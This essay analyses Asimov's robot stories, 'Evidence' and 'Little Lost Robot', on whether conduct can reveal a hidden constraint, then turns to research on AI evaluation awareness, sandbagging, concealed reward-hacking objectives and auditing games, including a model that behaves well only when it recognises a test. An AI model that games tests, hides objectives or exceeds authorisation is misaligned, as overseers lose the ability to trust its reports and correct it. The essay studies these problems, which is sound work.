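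The view has an awkward consequence for Byerley's bad acts. Suppose that he wronged the voters by staging the blow. If he is a robot, and the First Law compelled him to do it because he foresaw some greater harm, he could not have done otherwise and is not to blame. He could therefore be praised for the good that the Law made him do but never blamed for the bad. This would not apply only to robots, because Wolf would say the same of a human being whose upbringing had made him unable to act in any other way.

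A more serious objection is that acting responsibly is different from being responsible for what one does. A small boy who looks after his sister all afternoon has acted responsibly, but if she had got hurt we would have blamed his parents. Perhaps the credit for a robot's decency likewise belongs to whoever built it. In Asimov's story, U.S. Robots is already legally responsible for everything its robots do. But the comparison with the boy weakens as the agent gets more capable, and nobody in the story treats Byerley, who runs the city and later the world, as a child in someone's care.

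Frankfurt and Wolf disagree about blame, but on either view, if Byerley is a robot, he can't be denied praise merely because he could not have done wrong. Whether he deserves praise depends on his motive for doing right, which Kant thought we could never establish from experience.

### "Essentially decent"

Calvin shows no sign of these doubts when she tells Byerley that robots are "essentially decent." If she means that robots are decent by nature, she is praising them for something that Aristotle says cannot be a virtue. She would probably reply that this is why she prefers them. A man who wants to cheat but refrains out of duty may have more moral worth than one who has never been tempted, but most of us would rather have the second as a business partner or a friend. Calvin also feels towards Byerley as people usually feel towards a person. In "The Evitable Conflict" he is "one man she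 could like and trust", and she speaks of his death with deep sorrow, though she thinks he was a robot.

Béland and Legault also treat Byerley as a moral being. In the preface to their book, Béland calls him a moral robot who represents an ideal human being without faults, though he doubts that anyone will ever build such a robot. But being faultless is not obviously the same as being a moral agent. Their introduction quotes the writer Georges Vignaux, who says that robots able to make ethical choices would need a sort of soul, and that a morally autonomous being is often unpredictable because it judges for itself what is right. Vignaux wonders whether a robot could disobey an order to fire a missile at a house because it had worked out that the civilians inside far outnumbered the enemy fighters. An ordinary robot of Asimov's would refuse even if the house contained only fighters, because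 the First Law protects them too, so it would not have to judge anything about that particular house.

If moral agency requires the independence that Vignaux describes, the Laws make a robot faultless partly by denying it that independence. But Byerley is not a clear example. At their first meeting he surprises Calvin, whose profession is predicting robots, by guessing that she has food in her purse. He also seems to judge particular cases when he deals with criminals. A reader who knew only his conduct would have as much reason to call him a moral agent as to call any other character in the story one.

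This applies to people outside the story too. Calvin tells Quinn that only a robot or a thoroughly honourable person would act as Byerley does, but she overlooks people who, like Kant's shopkeeper, act well out of self-interest. A patient and ambitious lawyer could leave doubtful cases untried, give money to research and oppose the death penalty because he thought a reputation for decency might one day make him mayor. He would behave just like a decent man for as long as it helped his career, which might be all his life. Voters can't rule out this motive in any candidate, and if Kant is right, even the candidate can't be entirely sure he is free of it.

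If Harroway had taken the clear X-ray that Quinn wanted and it had shown ordinary human bones, the accusation that Byerley was a robot would have ended, but the voters would have known no more than before about whether he was a good man.

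## Do the Three Laws and human decency ever require different acts?

Calvin's claim that nobody can tell a robot from the very best of humans holds only if the two would always act alike. She matches each Law to a human duty, but two codes can agree in outline and still conflict over a particular order or danger. A decent person sometimes does what the Laws forbid, such as hitting an attacker, and someone who saw Byerley do that would have reason to think he was human. Quinn would gain more from an act that the Laws compel and no decent person would perform, because Byerley could reveal that he was a robot by performing it.

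### Eight situations

The table uses the familiar wording of the Laws, in which a robot obeys any human being. The last column gives a reason a clever robot could find in the Laws to act as the person would.

| Situation | What the Laws require | What a good person would do | How a clever robot could justify doing the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger gives a harmless, silly order | Obey | Comply or refuse, as he likes | Obeying would expose him, and the city would lose a good mayor |
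| A swindler orders him to deliver a letter | Obey, unless someone would come to harm | Refuse to help | The letter would harm the swindler's victims |
| A stranger orders him to kick a dog | Obey, since the Laws protect only humans | Refuse | The sight would distress the owner |
| An adult sets off on a dangerous climb | Stop him | Warn him and let him go | Stopping him would hurt him more than the risk justifies |
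| A mugger attacks him | Avoid injuring the mugger | Perhaps hit back | The mugger would go on to injure others |
| A mugger's victim fights back hard | Protect the mugger from her too | Help the victim | She is in more danger than the mugger |
| The truth would hurt a friend | Hide it | Usually tell it, kindly | The friend would suffer more on finding out later |
| Someone orders him to destroy himself for fun | Obey | Refuse | People who depend on him would suffer |

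Asimov worked out the case of the dangerous choice in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). At Hyper Base, a research station among the asteroids, physicists sometimes had to stand briefly in a gamma-ray field too weak to harm them in that time. The nearest robot would rush in to drag the man out. When the physicists explained that he could safely stay for half an hour, the robots answered that he might forget and stay for an hour. Strict orders to keep out did not stop them, because the First Law outranks the Second. In slightly stronger fields, the radiation destroyed the robot's brain before the robot reached the man. A human colleague would have let him stay and kept track of the time.

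If Byerley were that kind of robot, his friends would have noticed, and he would have had trouble holding the rally. When John asks whether there is danger of violence, Byerley says that he supposes there is, "in a theoretical sense", and then addresses fifty thousand angry people from a balcony. A robot that would not trust a physicist to watch the time would hardly have taken that chance with a crowd. So the rally is some evidence that he is human, though nobody in the story points this out, but it is mainly evidence that he is not an ordinary robot. The exceptional brain he has in Calvin's theory might have weighed a small risk of riot against the good that a decent mayor would do.

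In Asimov's "Liar!", a robot named Herbie can read minds, so he knows exactly what will hurt each person. He takes the First Law to forbid causing that hurt, so he lies, telling people whatever they want to hear. Byerley, by contrast, laughs in Lanning's face until Lanning stiffens with disapproval, then refuses the one favour Lanning came for. But he also begs Lanning's pardon in case the laughter offended him, and a robot that couldn't read minds might have laughed too, not realizing in time that it would offend.

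Byerley's response to an attack might not show whether he is a robot. Clarke points out that a robot could fight off a human being only if it was fast and deft enough not to injure him. But a gentle man might not fight back either, so passivity would not give Byerley away. Clarke also notes that the First Law does not distinguish good people from bad, so a robot may have to restrain the victim of an attack to protect the attacker. A photograph of Byerley holding a woman's arms while she fought off a mugger would have given Quinn far better evidence than a year of never seeing him eat.

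Kicking a dog on command would be almost as revealing. Clarke observes that the Laws recognise only human interests, not those of animals or plants. A robot ordered to kick a dog would therefore have to obey unless it noticed that some human being would mind, because the wording of the First Law doesn't protect the dog.

Every entry in the last column relies on the First Law, and nearly every one stretches the word "harm" to cover distress, lost money or a worse city government. Clarke quotes a character in one of Asimov's novels who says cynically that a robot may not hurt a human being unless it can prove that the hurt is for his own good in the end. A robot that reasons this freely can do whatever a decent person would do, but a less clever one would kick the dog and hold the woman's arms. So Calvin's conclusion that Byerley's conduct can never prove him a robot depends both on the Laws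 and on his being clever enough to find a reason for decency wherever their wording doesn't supply one.

### The order that nobody gives

Many readers of "Evidence" must have wondered why nobody simply gives Byerley an order. A reader named Seth raises this objection in a February 2024 Goodreads review, arguing that the Second Law should be the easiest to test. Someone could order Byerley to do something silly that matters to nobody and see whether he can refuse. Seth notes that the characters hardly ever tell Byerley to do anything, and suspects that Asimov avoided an obvious solution to make the plot look cleverer.

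Seth is nearly right about the text. John says "But tell me about your troubles", and Byerley does so at once, as anybody would. Lenton, the campaign manager, finds Byerley leafing through his speech and says "Put that down, Steve." Asimov doesn't say whether he does. The only other order of any importance is "Hit me!", which a robot ought to refuse because obeying it would break the First Law.

The objection has little force in the magazine version, where a robot obeys "authorized personnel". A stranger's order would not bind Byerley even if he were a robot, so refusing one would not show that he is human. If John built him, John is probably the person with authority, and Quinn can't ask John to run the test. In the better-known wording, anyone could give the order.

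Seth also replies that if a robot Byerley obeyed silly orders, people would find out he was a robot, he would lose the election, and he could not prevent all the harm he might prevent as mayor. The First Law would therefore require him to refuse. Seth adds that the same reasoning could excuse the punch. If the Laws were not open to this sort of argument, he says, every robot would leave its work to fight malaria or poverty, since the First Law forbids it to let people come to harm through inaction.

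The malaria example counts in Calvin's favour. Asimov's robots mine ore and look after children, so something must limit the inaction clause. Taken literally, the clause would make a robot spend all its time preventing harm to humans, and conduct would be an excellent test because hardly any human being does that. Whatever limits the clause makes the robots more like ordinary decent people, who help when someone near them needs it and otherwise get on with their jobs.

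But the reply covers only orders that would expose a robot if he obeyed them. After Quinn's accusation, when the whole city was watching for signs of obedience, a robot would have had reason to refuse a reporter who shouted "Stand on one leg!" Suppose instead that two years earlier, a stranger on a train who suspected nothing had privately told Byerley to change seats for no reason. Obeying would not have exposed him, so refusing would have prevented no harm, and the Second Law would have required a robot to obey. A refusal would therefore have been fairly good evidence that he was human.

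"Little Lost Robot" suggests another excuse, which doesn't require the robot to predict an election or calculate how many people a good mayor might save. A robot in that story lies to Calvin although she has strictly ordered it to tell the truth. Bogert, a mathematician at U.S. Robots, explains that it is obeying an earlier order, given with the greatest urgency by the person with the most authority over it, which no later order can cancel. If John had told his robot, with all the force he could, to live as a man and let nobody discover otherwise, it could refuse every order that a man would refuse.

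Because both excuses are available, no single order would settle the matter, but a long series might. Suppose that a decent man would obey half of the harmless, silly orders strangers gave him, and that a robot would obey them all. The man would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of obeying ten in a row, so that result would be about a thousand times more likely from a robot. On the earlier assumption that one man in 10,000 like Byerley is a robot, ten obedient responses would raise the probability that he is one to about 9%. That isn't proof, and an unusually obliging man would also obey all ten, but it is stronger evidence than Byerley's whole spotless record alone.

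A robot could escape the test if it knew that the orders formed a series and that people refuse about half of them. It would then refuse about half itself, and Quinn would learn nothing, because its responses would be just as likely from a man as from a robot. Considering each order separately would not be enough, because no single act of obedience would expose it.

### Are the Laws a good morality?

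Clarke and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson deny, for different reasons, that the Laws are basically sound. If either is right, Byerley's defenders can't appeal to the Laws' soundness to dismiss small differences over dogs and silly orders.

Clarke treats Asimov's fiction as a long thought experiment about controlling machines. He accepts Calvin's remark that the Laws contain the guiding principles of many ethical systems, yet concludes that the stories refute the idea Asimov began with, that a set of rules can reliably control what robots do. One of his arguments is that a robot has to decide what counts as an order, as harm and even as a human being, and the rules can't settle this. In one story a man tells a robot to pull a bar towards it firmly, and the robot, which is much stronger than he is, bends the bar and wrecks an experiment. In *Robots and Empire* the robots realise that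 their designers could define "human" as narrowly as they liked. A robot with a narrow definition could injure anyone outside it without breaking the First Law.

A robot can avoid only the harm it foresees. In an example Clarke takes from Asimov's fiction, a murderer could tell one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve the milk, and neither would know it was helping to poison someone. Clarke also tries to write down the unstated rules behind the stories. They include a rule that no robot may act unless the Laws govern it, a rule that robots must do the work they were programmed for, a ban on building robots without the Laws, and further rules for robots that supervise other robots. He thinks any real code would be longer still, and probably vaguer.

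Clarke's evidence comes from stories, and he says that Asimov meant the Laws as a literary device, ambiguous enough to keep producing plots. Stories in which the Laws worked smoothly would have been dull, so the failures Asimov published don't show how often rules fail. But Clarke needs to show only that they can fail. His argument both supports and weakens Calvin's position. A robot that must interpret its rules will look more like a person, who does the same, and so will be harder to detect. But it will also be less dependable than the incorruptible ruler she hopes for.

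Anderson, in *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, objects to what the Laws demand of the robot itself. Her example is "The Bicentennial Man", a later Asimov story about Andrew, a household robot who wins his legal freedom and wants people to accept him as a man. Bullies stop him on his way to the library and order him to take off his clothes, then to take himself apart. He has to obey because the Second Law outranks the Third, and he can't push them away without the risk of hurting them, which the First Law forbids. A man whose family Andrew had served arrives in time to save him.

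Anderson argues that the Laws are wrong whether or not such a robot matters morally, and first considers the case where it does. Philosophers have proposed tests for moral standing, which means that others must take one's interests into account. Jeremy Bentham's test was the ability to suffer, Kant's was self-consciousness, and Michael Tooley's was the ability to want the thing one claims a right to. Andrew says he enjoys his carving, quivers when he realises he can't protect himself, and tells a judge that he wishes to be free. Anderson thinks he meets most of the tests, if not all, and that it is immoral to build such a being to be a slave.

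If the robot instead has no moral standing, Anderson relies on Kant's view of animals. Kant thought that we owe animals nothing directly, but that we should treat them well for humanity's sake, because people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. Anderson says the Laws let people abuse a machine that resembles a human being, which may teach them to abuse human beings too. The bullies do turn on Andrew's rescuer next and insult him.

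Anderson's argument is stronger where it assumes that robots have moral standing than where it relies on Kant. The Kantian part depends on the psychological claim that mistreating robots makes people crueller to one another, which a scene Asimov invented can't support. It also seems to blame the Laws for what people do, since the Laws tell robots what to do and don't give people permission to do anything. Anderson concedes this in a note to the journal version of her paper (2007), though she thinks that without other rules people would naturally take the Laws as permission. A government could address this problem by outlawing the tormenting of robots, without changing the robots' brains. Such a law would not be enough if robots have moral standing, because if Andrew has interests of his own, it is wrong that he must give them up whenever someone tells him to.

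Like Calvin, Anderson doesn't think that robots would be morally worse than people. She says that Andrew behaves better than most of the humans he meets, and that a machine could follow a consistent principle more faithfully than people, who let their emotions carry them away.

The Three Laws and human decency require different responses to a frivolous order to destroy oneself. Calvin tells Quinn that good people obey even when it interferes with their comfort or safety. She doesn't say that they would take themselves apart to amuse some bullies, and nobody would admire a man who did. Kant's principle that we must never treat humanity merely as a means covers ourselves as well as others, so a decent man has a duty to himself to refuse. The Laws give a robot no such duty, and it may refuse only if its loss would harm a human being.

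If Byerley were a robot, John would be such a human being, because he would surely grieve for Byerley. Byerley could therefore refuse the bullies just as a man would, though a man would refuse partly for his own sake and the robot only for John's. Asimov seems to have felt the difficulty. Clarke reports that in the later novels, engineers on worlds other than Earth strengthen the Third Law so that a robot questions an order to destroy itself and obeys only for a legitimate reason.

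### One robot among sixty-three

Calvin has more success in "Little Lost Robot", where she has to tell two kinds of robot apart. To stop the rescues at Hyper Base, the government had secretly ordered robots that must not harm a human being but need not prevent harm. They looked exactly like ordinary robots of their model, the NS-2 or Nestor. Gerald Black, a young physicist behind with his work, lost his temper with one of them, Nestor 10. He swore at it and told it to go lose itself. A cargo ship at the base was carrying sixty-two ordinary Nestors. Nestor 10 hid among them, and all sixty-three robots denied having worked at the base.

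Modified and ordinary robots would behave identically almost all the time. Calvin explains the danger to Bogert with an example. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight over a man without breaking its version of the Law, because it would know it was quick enough to catch the weight. Once the weight was falling, the robot could change its mind and do nothing. Clarke takes this example to show that a partial law may be worse than it looks, and that people who rely on such laws need a way to check that each robot has them.

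Calvin begins by interviewing all sixty-three robots, asking each the same questions in the same neutral voice, which takes five hours. Bogert graphs the wording and response times of their answers and finds nothing outside the normal range. Calvin isn't surprised, and doesn't want to rely on a small irregularity in a graph. She says that if that were all she had, she would destroy every one of them to be safe, at thirty thousand dollars each.

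In the first performance test, a man sits in a chair in the middle of a circle of robots, and a weight falls towards him until a beam knocks it aside at the last moment. The First Law compels an ordinary robot to jump forward, even after the third or fourth fall, when it must know that the man is safe. Nestor 10 isn't compelled to jump, but it is free to, and it jumps with the others all ten times. Bogert had hoped that surprise would slow it on the first fall, but these robots make a chosen movement as fast as a forced one, so the graphs of their responses all look alike.

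Calvin realizes she must make it impossible for Nestor 10 to choose. She has electric cables laid between the robots and the man's chair and tells the robots that touching them means death, though a relay would actually cut the current if a robot stepped on one. She expects ordinary robots to run to the man anyway, because the First Law outranks the Third. Nestor 10 has no duty to rescue him and no order to cross the cables, so the Third Law should keep it in its seat. When the weight falls, none of the sixty-three robots moves.

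She questions them again one by one, and the first twenty-eight tell her nearly the same story. They would gladly have died to save the man, but a robot that died on the way could not have saved him, and if it lived it might save somebody else later. When she asks who thought of this, they say one of them did the night before, but they don't remember which. Nestor 10 could not make itself behave like the others, so it had persuaded them not to try to save the man.

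This failure matters for Byerley too. The sixty-two ordinary robots had the complete First Law, but they sat and watched a weight fall on a man because an argument had convinced them that this was allowed. If a robot's conduct under the Laws depends so much on which arguments it has heard, Calvin can't tell from their wording alone what a robot would have to do, even in the plainest emergency she can arrange.

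For the last test, Calvin looks for another difference between Nestor 10 and the ordinary Nestors. Black mentions that the technicians taught the modified Nestors physics after they reached the base, and the ordinary Nestors on the ship haven't been taught it. Ordinary Nestors can sense radiation but, unlike Nestor 10, can't tell one kind from another. Bogert suggests questioning the robots about gamma rays, but Calvin forbids it because Nestor 10 could pretend to know nothing and would then be on its guard.

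Instead Bogert tells each robot privately that there will be gamma rays between it and the man in danger, that they would destroy its brain at once, and that if it detects them it may as well stay where it is. Nobody lets the robots talk to one another afterwards. This time Calvin sits in the chair herself, and the rays are really harmless infrared. When the weight falls, sixty-two robots sense radiation, remember the warning and stay still. One, Nestor 10, gets up and takes two steps. It had recognised the rays as harmless and started to run to her because it expected all the others to do so. It remembered only a moment later that they could not tell infrared from gamma rays. Calvin orders it to come to her, and it is pinning her to the floor when Black floods the room with real gamma rays, which destroy it.

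### What made the last test work

Calvin's three tests suggest that a tester needs an act on which the two constraints differ and which the subject cannot recognise as decisive. In the first test, the modified Law allowed Nestor 10 to do exactly what the full Law compelled the others to do. In the second, the two versions of the Law required different acts, but Calvin had told the robots about the cables beforehand, and Nestor 10 understood what they were for. In the third, Nestor 10 knew it was being tested but gave itself away by running, because it thought it had to run to blend in.

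Strictly, the third test detected physics lessons, not the missing half of the First Law. An ordinary Nestor with the same lessons would also have known that the rays were harmless and would have run to rescue Calvin. The test worked because the lessons happened to go with the weakened Law in that group of robots. A tester can therefore use any trait that reliably accompanies the hidden constraint, and may do better with one that the subject isn't trying to hide. But the test is only as good as the tester's knowledge of how the two kinds of robot were made and trained.

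Calvin was lucky as well. By her own account, Nestor 10 was so anxious to feel superior that it briefly didn't want to remember that ordinary robots knew less than human beings. A calmer robot would have stayed seated with the other sixty-two, and she would have learned nothing. She had no better idea to try next.

Quinn would have found it harder to design such a test. Calvin knew that exactly one of her sixty-three robots was the wrong kind, and she could compare it with the other sixty-two. Quinn has one suspect and has never seen another humanoid robot. He also knows too little about what Byerley, if he is a robot, would know or sense that a man would not. If Byerley's builder had given him the Nestors' ability to sense radiation, for example, he might react to an invisible beam aimed at a bystander, which no human would notice. Asimov doesn't say whether Byerley has this ability.

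The demand that Byerley hit someone fails the condition too, because his own men had spread the word that it was the decisive act. Harmless orders would have met it much better, as long as nobody gave them in public. In the year before Lanning's visit, Byerley had no clear reason to think anyone suspected him of being a robot, so Quinn's men could have sent strangers to tell him to change seats or carry a parcel across the road, and counted how often he refused. Quinn tells Lanning that his investigators have gone through Byerley's past and have never seen him eat, drink or sleep. He also hints at "other factors", but he never mentions giving Byerley an order.

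## Can conduct be trusted when the agent knows it is being tested?

Byerley's punch was the only event in the campaign that seemed to settle whether he was a robot, and he had arranged most of it. After the election he told Calvin that his own men had quietly spread the claims that he had never hit a man, that he was unable to, and that failing to hit one under provocation would prove him a robot. He then gave "a silly speech in public" and waited for somebody to provoke him. By Calvin's argument the third claim is false, but people who believed it were also ready to believe that anyone who does hit a man must be human.

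Byerley admits to planning the rumour and the occasion, but not to supplying the victim. He says only that "some fool fell for it", which he would say whether or not the fool was a robot. The thin man he punches has popping eyes and, as he falls, a face with nothing on it "but blank, blank surprise". That description fits a hastily finished machine and an excitable man who has just been punched equally well. Byerley's own people carried the man inside, so nobody else had a chance to examine him.

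### What the punch was worth

On the invented figures used for Quinn's evidence, the probability that Byerley is a robot was 77% before the speech, or odds of about 3.4 to 1. Suppose a human in his place would have thrown the punch half the time. A voter who takes the scene at face value might put the chance of a robot throwing it at only 0.05, which allows for a robot that harms one person to spare many. The likelihood ratio is then 0.05 to 0.5, or one tenth, and the probability that Byerley is a robot falls to about 25%.

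A voter who suspects a trick might instead put a robot's chance of throwing the punch at 40%, because a robot clever enough to run for mayor would probably think of staging the blow, and this one had a friend able to build the victim. The ratio is then 0.8, and the probability that Byerley is a robot falls only to about 73%. Only voters who put a robot's chance of throwing the punch below about 15% would end up thinking Byerley more likely to be human than a robot.

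Staging the scene doesn't by itself count against Byerley, since a human candidate facing the same charge would have had good reason to stage it too. It matters because a robot could more easily throw a staged punch.

John's absence makes it easier still. He was in the country for longer than the two months Lanning thought it would take to build a humanoid robot, and he came back the day before the speech. If a second robot required that absence, while a human Byerley would have sent his sick friend to the country half the time, the punch and the absence together have a ratio of 0.4 to 0.25, and the probability that Byerley is a robot rises to about 85%. A voter who knew all this could reasonably have been more suspicious of Byerley after the punch than before it.

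### Was Calvin fooled?

The newspapers reported Calvin's "He's human" as an official verdict, but it should have added little to the evidence of the punch, since she had seen only what the crowd saw. Her opinion was worth more than a voter's only if she could tell a human victim from a robot, and she drove away without going near the man Byerley hit.

Asimov's text gives some reason to think that Calvin believed her verdict. She had told Lanning that she would sooner resign than lie for the company, and the verdict follows from the test she had described to Quinn. Her later theory depends on when John left and returned, which she may have learned from Quinn only after giving her verdict.

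But she had also heard Lanning's estimate of two months, and she knew from her own example of the madman that a blow was not conclusive. She had a motive too, since she would have welcomed a robot as mayor, and she avoided a second question by leaving at once.

The story doesn't settle what Calvin believes as she drives off after the speech. When she meets Byerley before the inauguration, she hints that the thin man was a robot, yet promises not to tell Quinn about Byerley's late nights. She never publicly corrects her verdict that Byerley is human, and she tells the journalist what she thinks only after his death. So she may have been deceived at the speech, but by the inauguration she is complicit, at least in keeping quiet.

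### The same inference about AI models

Companies that build AI models test them before release, partly to find out whether they will break rules or cause harm. When a model behaves well in the tests, people infer that something in it will keep its conduct good in ordinary use. The voters made the same kind of inference about Byerley, although none of the AI researchers discussed below draws the comparison.

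Conduct is weaker evidence if a model can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways this could spoil a result. A model might behave well because it is being tested, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also behave badly because it has recognised a simulation in which its acts have no real consequences.

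The last possibility resembles Calvin's theory of the punch, in which Byerley could hit the thin man because he knew he would not be hurting a human being. It means that bad conduct in a test, like good conduct, is open to doubt.

### What testing cannot separate

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the difficulty as a theorem. Let θ stand for a complete account of how an agent behaves in every possible situation. The agent responds to the exchange so far, *h*, and perhaps also to some cue *z* that tends to differ between tests and ordinary use, such as the format of the questions. The account θ gives the probability of each action *a* the agent might take, written

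π_θ(a | h, z)

The theorem assumes that:

1. The tester observes the agent in only a finite set of situations.
2. The agent is flexible enough for its behaviour to depend on *z*.
3. Two different accounts, θ and θ′, give the same behaviour in every situation the tester observes and different behaviour in some of the others.

For example, θ could describe an agent that always keeps its rules, and θ′ one that keeps them only during tests.

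The proof multiplies probabilities. The chance of any particular test record is the chance of the tester's moves times the chance of the agent's replies, averaged over the cues the agent might have received. The tester's moves don't depend on which account is true, and by the third assumption the agent's replies don't either. So for every record D that the tests could produce,

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)

The likelihood ratio between the two accounts is therefore exactly one, whatever the results, so even a thousand perfect scores from the same tests would leave the odds between them unchanged. Santos-Grueiro calls the accounts that fit the tests equally well the indistinguishability set. Passing shows that some account in this set is true of the agent, but not which one.

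Calvin's robot and her very good man form a set of this kind, but she thinks they would act alike in every situation, so the city could expect much the same mayor either way. By contrast, θ and θ′ differ in exactly the situations nobody has observed, and a model is used mostly in such situations.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that must cross a grid without stepping in lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always mark the bridge. In ordinary use they appear only half the time. One version of the agent always avoids the lava, and another takes the safe path only when it detects plenty of guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In ordinary use the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%, which is nearly every time the guardrails were missing. The second version fails because it depends on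 a feature that the tests always had, not because it plans to deceive anyone.

The third assumption, that two accounts agree on everything the tester can observe, almost immediately implies that the tester can't tell them apart. The theorem doesn't show how likely any given model is to fit θ′, so a tester with good reason to think θ′ rare can still be fairly confident after a clean result. Santos-Grueiro replies that training methods don't reliably prevent such models, and supports this by deliberately making a simple one with ordinary methods. This shows that such models are possible, but not how often they arise unintentionally.

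Santos-Grueiro points out that the theorem doesn't make testing useless. Tests can find failures and rule out agents that would have failed them. Good conduct doesn't imply deception either. But a good result in one set of tests doesn't guarantee good conduct in every other situation.

The second formal result is more useful, because it suggests a remedy. An agent can respond to being tested only through cues that give the test away. Let S be the setting, a test or ordinary use with equal probability, and let I(Z; S) measure how much the cues reveal about it, from 0 if they reveal nothing to about 0.69 if they reveal everything. Let V be the largest difference the setting can make to the probability of anything the agent might do. Then

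V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; S))

If the cues reveal nothing about whether the agent is being tested, it must behave the same way whether tested or not. If they reveal 0.005 nats of information, no act can be more than 10 percentage points likelier in one setting than in the other. The limit weakens quickly, and from 0.5 nats upwards it allows any difference. Byerley had complete information on the balcony because he had written the test.

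### How well models recognise a test

Li and colleagues measured how well twelve models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of models at work in tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

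The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. In a similar 2025 study of 1,000 records by Needham and colleagues, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of models acting as agents. The two studies used different records, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.89 is a poor measure of progress.

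These scores measure how well a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested. They also found that a set of questions suited to one model can understate another's ability by up to 0.08, and that about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations came from which model had written them. Every model they used as a judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's writing the least test-like.

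Another method is to read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. According to Li and colleagues, the research group Apollo Research found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned evaluations in up to a third of its runs on certain tests. Anthropic reported that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are only lower limits, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

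Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor did. Anthropic warned against relying on this apparent improvement, because other analyses suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Mowshowitz expects future versions to recognise tests better and mention them less, but agrees with Anthropic that test results have not suffered much so far. In June 2026 Anthropic described the rates of test awareness in a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, as "significant, and not always verbalized". It also reported that another new model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models.

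Researchers can also look for test recognition in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the activity that test prompts produce from the activity that ordinary prompts produce. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, did this with 15 models and found that the signal grew steadily with model size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate the two kinds of prompt in all six models it studied, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. A probe might respond to the style of the prompts and not to anything like a belief about being tested. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal activity associated with awareness changed the models' safety-related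 behaviour.

#### What a recognised test is worth

Some invented figures show how a model's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence from a clean record. Suppose a well-trained model breaks a rule in 1% of situations, whether or not they are tests. A badly trained model never breaks the rule in a test it recognises, but breaks it in 50% of all other situations. Each model passes ten tests in a row.

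| Share of tests the badly trained model recognises | Likelihood ratio for good training after ten clean tests |
|---|---|
| None | about 930 |
| Half | about 16 |
| Four in five | about 2.6 |
| All | about 0.9 |

If the badly trained model recognises none of the tests, ten passes are very strong evidence. If it recognises four in five, ten passes are worth slightly more than one pass on a test it can't recognise. In the last row, the clean record counts slightly against the model, because a well-trained one would sometimes have failed a test. Quinn was suspicious of Byerley's spotless record for a similar reason.

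A dispute about GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, concerns this kind of calculation. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies in its products, and that Astra never did.

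A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* (2026), objects to OpenAI's evidence from a test in which Astra ignored a planted temptation that Sol mostly took. In at least half the instances, Astra's written reasoning discussed how OpenAI would grade it, so its restraint there may show only that it recognised a trap. The objection is weaker for the other instances, unless Astra also recognised the trap in those without writing so. Within a week of the release, OpenAI partly conceded the general point in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The note says that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

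### Searching for a planted objective

Nobody can check a verdict on Byerley, because Asimov never reveals what he was. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises one such experiment, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high marks by exploiting flaws in the marking, and to conceal that objective. Four teams of people who didn't know what was hidden then investigated the model with auditing tools, and three found it.

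Auditors can therefore sometimes find an objective that a model has learned to conceal. But one model and four teams give only a rough idea of how often they succeed, and the test can't be repeated with people who already know the objective.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team of three or four people prepared models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on certain tasks. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. To win outright, the blue team had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% chance of being one, and every innocent model no more than 50%. It also had to give evidence others could follow. Sheshadri and colleagues report that studying the models' conduct was not enough to identify the sandbagging ones.

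Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an auditor that was itself a language model, so that they could repeat the game. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of one model, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 versions. The auditor investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour.

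With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor included the right answer among its guesses in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied pieces of text for the suspect to continue, outside the usual chat format. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had made the suspect. Averaged across the tools, the auditor's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

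One of the planted behaviours was close to evaluation awareness. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this by talking to the model. A technique that Marks and colleagues had introduced, which made the model write the human side of a conversation instead of its own, worked far better. The model invented users who claimed to work for Anthropic, and the auditor then tried that claim. The auditor found the behaviour this way in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

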